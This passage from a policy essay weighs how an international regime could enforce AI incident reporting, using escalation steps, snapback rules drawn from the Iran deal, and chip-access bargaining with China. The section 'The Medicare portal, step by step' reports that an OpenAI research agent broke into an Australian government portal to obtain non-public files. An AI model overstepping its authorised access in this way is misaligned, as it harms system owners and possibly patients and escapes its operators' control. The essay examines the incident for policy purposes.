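The European Union's powers come closest to a working set of steps for tying access to compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, and that developers can be fined for misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and restricting the model is a later step. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach, and in early December it was still planning formal proceedings.

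These steps apply to companies. A similar series for countries might look like this, with invented deadlines:

| Step | What sets it off | What members do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A credible sign of a hidden incident, or a missed deadline | Ask questions in private | 14 days |
| Review | No answer, or one that doesn't fit the evidence | Send the case to the technical panel | 60 days |
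| Loss of early research access | The panel finds a breach, or the country won't cooperate | Stop sending detailed findings and pause joint projects | 6 months |
| Loss of market privileges | The country still hasn't put the breach right | End fast approval of its AI products and suspend the developer responsible | Until restoration |
| Restoration | A full account, a repair and a check by the panel | Return both benefits | 30 days |

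A country would have more than eight months between the first query and the loss of market privileges. Most cases should end at the first step, because late notices often have innocent causes and a private query lets officials correct a mistake without public embarrassment. The country would lose research access first because withdrawing it disrupts trade less, though members would still share urgent safety findings with everyone.

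Emergency warnings stay outside these steps, so members should keep test-calling the contact point even of a country that has lost every other benefit.

A country that admits to hiding an old incident before anyone asks should lose less access than one caught hiding an incident, and it should lose nothing for the incident itself. Otherwise, a government that hid something under a previous minister would have a strong reason to keep hiding it. Members might limit the penalty for voluntary admissions to a few months without early access to research.

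The weakness of these steps is that a temporary suspension deters less than permanent expulsion. In the invented example, permanent expulsion gave an expected loss of 13.5, more than the 12 that a country saved by hiding an incident. A suspension of n years gives an expected loss of 13.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), or only 5.5 for five years. The suspension would have to last 21 years before the expected loss exceeded 12. Alternatively, members could keep the five-year suspension and raise the yearly benefit from 5 to about 8.5. After the reporting cost of 2 a year, the country would then have 6.5 a year to lose instead of 3, which brings the expected loss to about 12. A regime that lets countries back within a reasonable time will therefore deter them from hiding modest incidents much better than from hiding disasters.

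### Snapback

Members may also back down from imposing a penalty when one is due. A snapback rule could reduce this risk by making the penalty take effect automatically unless members vote to stop it. The best-known example is in the Iran nuclear deal.

Normally, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, made the return of sanctions the default. If a participant in the deal told the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could veto that resolution, but they couldn't use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

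Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

The rule worked as its drafters intended, since Iran's supporters couldn't block the penalty. But Russia and China declared the penalty legally void and said they wouldn't enforce it, and Iran didn't return to compliance. The United States had also tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but it failed because almost every other Council member refused to recognise the request, on the grounds that it had left the deal two years before.

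An AI regime could apply the same rule to market privileges. A country that still hadn't corrected its breach 30 days after the research suspension ended would lose its privileges unless most members voted to continue them. Only a member that met the four duties itself could start the process, which would answer the 2020 objection. The panel would have to find a breach first, so that a country couldn't use the rule to harass a rival.

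Enforcement would depend less on countries friendly to the accused than it did with Iran, because each member controls access to its own market. If Malaysia ignored the decision, Chinese companies would keep their privileges there but still lose them in Europe. The penalty would weaken as more members ignored the decision.

### The Medicare portal, step by step

An Australian case shows how the four duties would apply. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research public spending on medicines. When the agent couldn't get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

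OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, according to Information Age, which used emails and messages the government released to parliament. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery a day earlier, which may again be due to the time difference. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September.

| When a 72-hour clock starts | When it runs out | How late the email was |
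|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in, 19 June | 22 June | 80 days |
| OpenAI finds out, by 12 August | 15 August | At least 26 days |
| The US government finds out | No public date | Unknown |

OpenAI was almost four weeks late even when the time is counted from discovery, which is the fairer measure. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Fischer and Presta, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

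A two-part notice would remove this excuse. Within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to report only which system its agent had entered, when, and whether the intrusion had stopped. The full account could have come weeks later. The delay in reporting mattered because the portal's security flaw was still there when Australian staff checked in September, and anyone else could have found it.

OpenAI would be responsible for those 26 days. No federal law clearly required it to tell American officials, so the US government could truthfully say that it had no notice to pass on. But the United States would fail the first of the four duties because it has no such law. Australia would send any query to the American contact point, and the remedy would be legislation.

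Australia would also be partly at fault. OpenAI's message went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. OpenAI chose a poor address, but a country that wants notice within 72 hours has to publish a better one and have someone monitor it.

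Australia might never have found out about the incident if OpenAI had said nothing, so OpenAI should face a penalty for its late notice, but a much smaller one than for silence. The Australian review also recommends exploring protection for developers that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing rules that limit how the government can use what companies tell it about cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and admitted they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the planned law.

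Australia is an ally with a free press and a parliament that published the emails. Between the United States and China, a 26-day delay could look like preparation for an attack, and neither government would likely release its messages.

### Handing over from chips

The United States can still offer China relief from chip restrictions, though nobody knows how long China will want it. A promise to report incidents in return for chips would end when the supply did, so American negotiators would gain most by asking for things that would still exist after the chips were obsolete, such as a reporting law, a staffed contact point and a record of joint exercises.

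They could also ask for reciprocal access, with each country sending the other its detailed incident analyses and letting the other's experts join its testing exercises. Both would then have something to lose by leaving, even once chips no longer mattered. Beijing would certainly ask for an American federal reporting law in return, and it would have a good case.

The new benefits have to start early. In the invented example, chip access was worth 10 at first, and its value halved every two years. Suppose a package of market and research benefits grows by 1 a year until it reaches 5. The two cases to compare are starting the package next year and starting it after chip access has lost nearly all its value.

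| Years from now | Chips | Total if the new benefits start in year 1 | Total if they start in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

With the early start, the total never falls below 5, so the expected loss from hiding an incident always exceeds the 12 that the country saves. At the outset, that loss is about 18, which is the sum of each year's total minus the reporting cost of 2, discounted as before and multiplied by the 0.5 chance of discovery. With the late start, the expected loss at the outset is only about 10.6, even though chip access is still valuable, because the country anticipates the later years when the total is low. It would hide such an incident until about year six. This assumes that the country believes the later benefits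 will arrive, and starting late is even worse if it doesn't.

Other countries have reason to doubt that benefits promised by the United States would last. The Iran nuclear deal rested on the president's authority, and Donald Trump left it in 2018 although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Iran began exceeding them the following year. Writing the benefits into a statute would help, because a president couldn't then end them alone except on grounds the statute allowed. The EU offers more assurance, since changing its market rules normally takes a vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states. Chinese statutes would reassure American officials less, because the Communist Party stands above the courts. Those officials would have to rely more on China's record of sending notices and answering calls.

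Making benefits permanent creates the opposite fear, that a country will take them and stop reporting. Karson and Koh describe a key American concern that China will demand concessions merely for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. In the 1990s, the president had to renew normal tariff rates on Chinese goods each year, which let the United States attach conditions. In 1993 Bill Clinton made the next renewal depend on progress in human rights. A year later he acknowledged that China hadn't made enough progress, but he renewed the rates anyway and dropped the condition, after American companies had lobbied hard to protect their trade. In 2000 Congress voted to make the rates permanent, which removed the annual threat of losing them.

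Clinton threatened almost the whole trading relationship, which was too much to give up. Fast approval for AI products is a much smaller benefit to withdraw. A statute with a snapback rule could also avoid the choice between threatening to withdraw the benefit every year and granting it permanently. The benefit would continue by default, so an honest country wouldn't have to worry about each renewal, but it would lapse if the panel found a breach that the country didn't correct.

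Trading chip access for compliance in small steps would limit what either side could gain by taking a concession and giving nothing back. China might open a contact point and take part in one exercise, and the United States might then license six months of rented computing power. Once a Chinese reporting law that met the agreed standard took effect, the licence could run for a year. If China stopped cooperating, the United States would have lost only a few months of leverage. China would still have a reporting office that was useful at home if the United States broke its word.

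Even this exchange needs an American administration willing to license computing power for Chinese companies and a Congress willing to allow it. It also makes export controls part of the negotiation, which could delay everything else. If the United States won't make the offer, the handover would have to begin with countries that still want American chips and with the EU's market rules. China's first reason to join would then be access to those markets.
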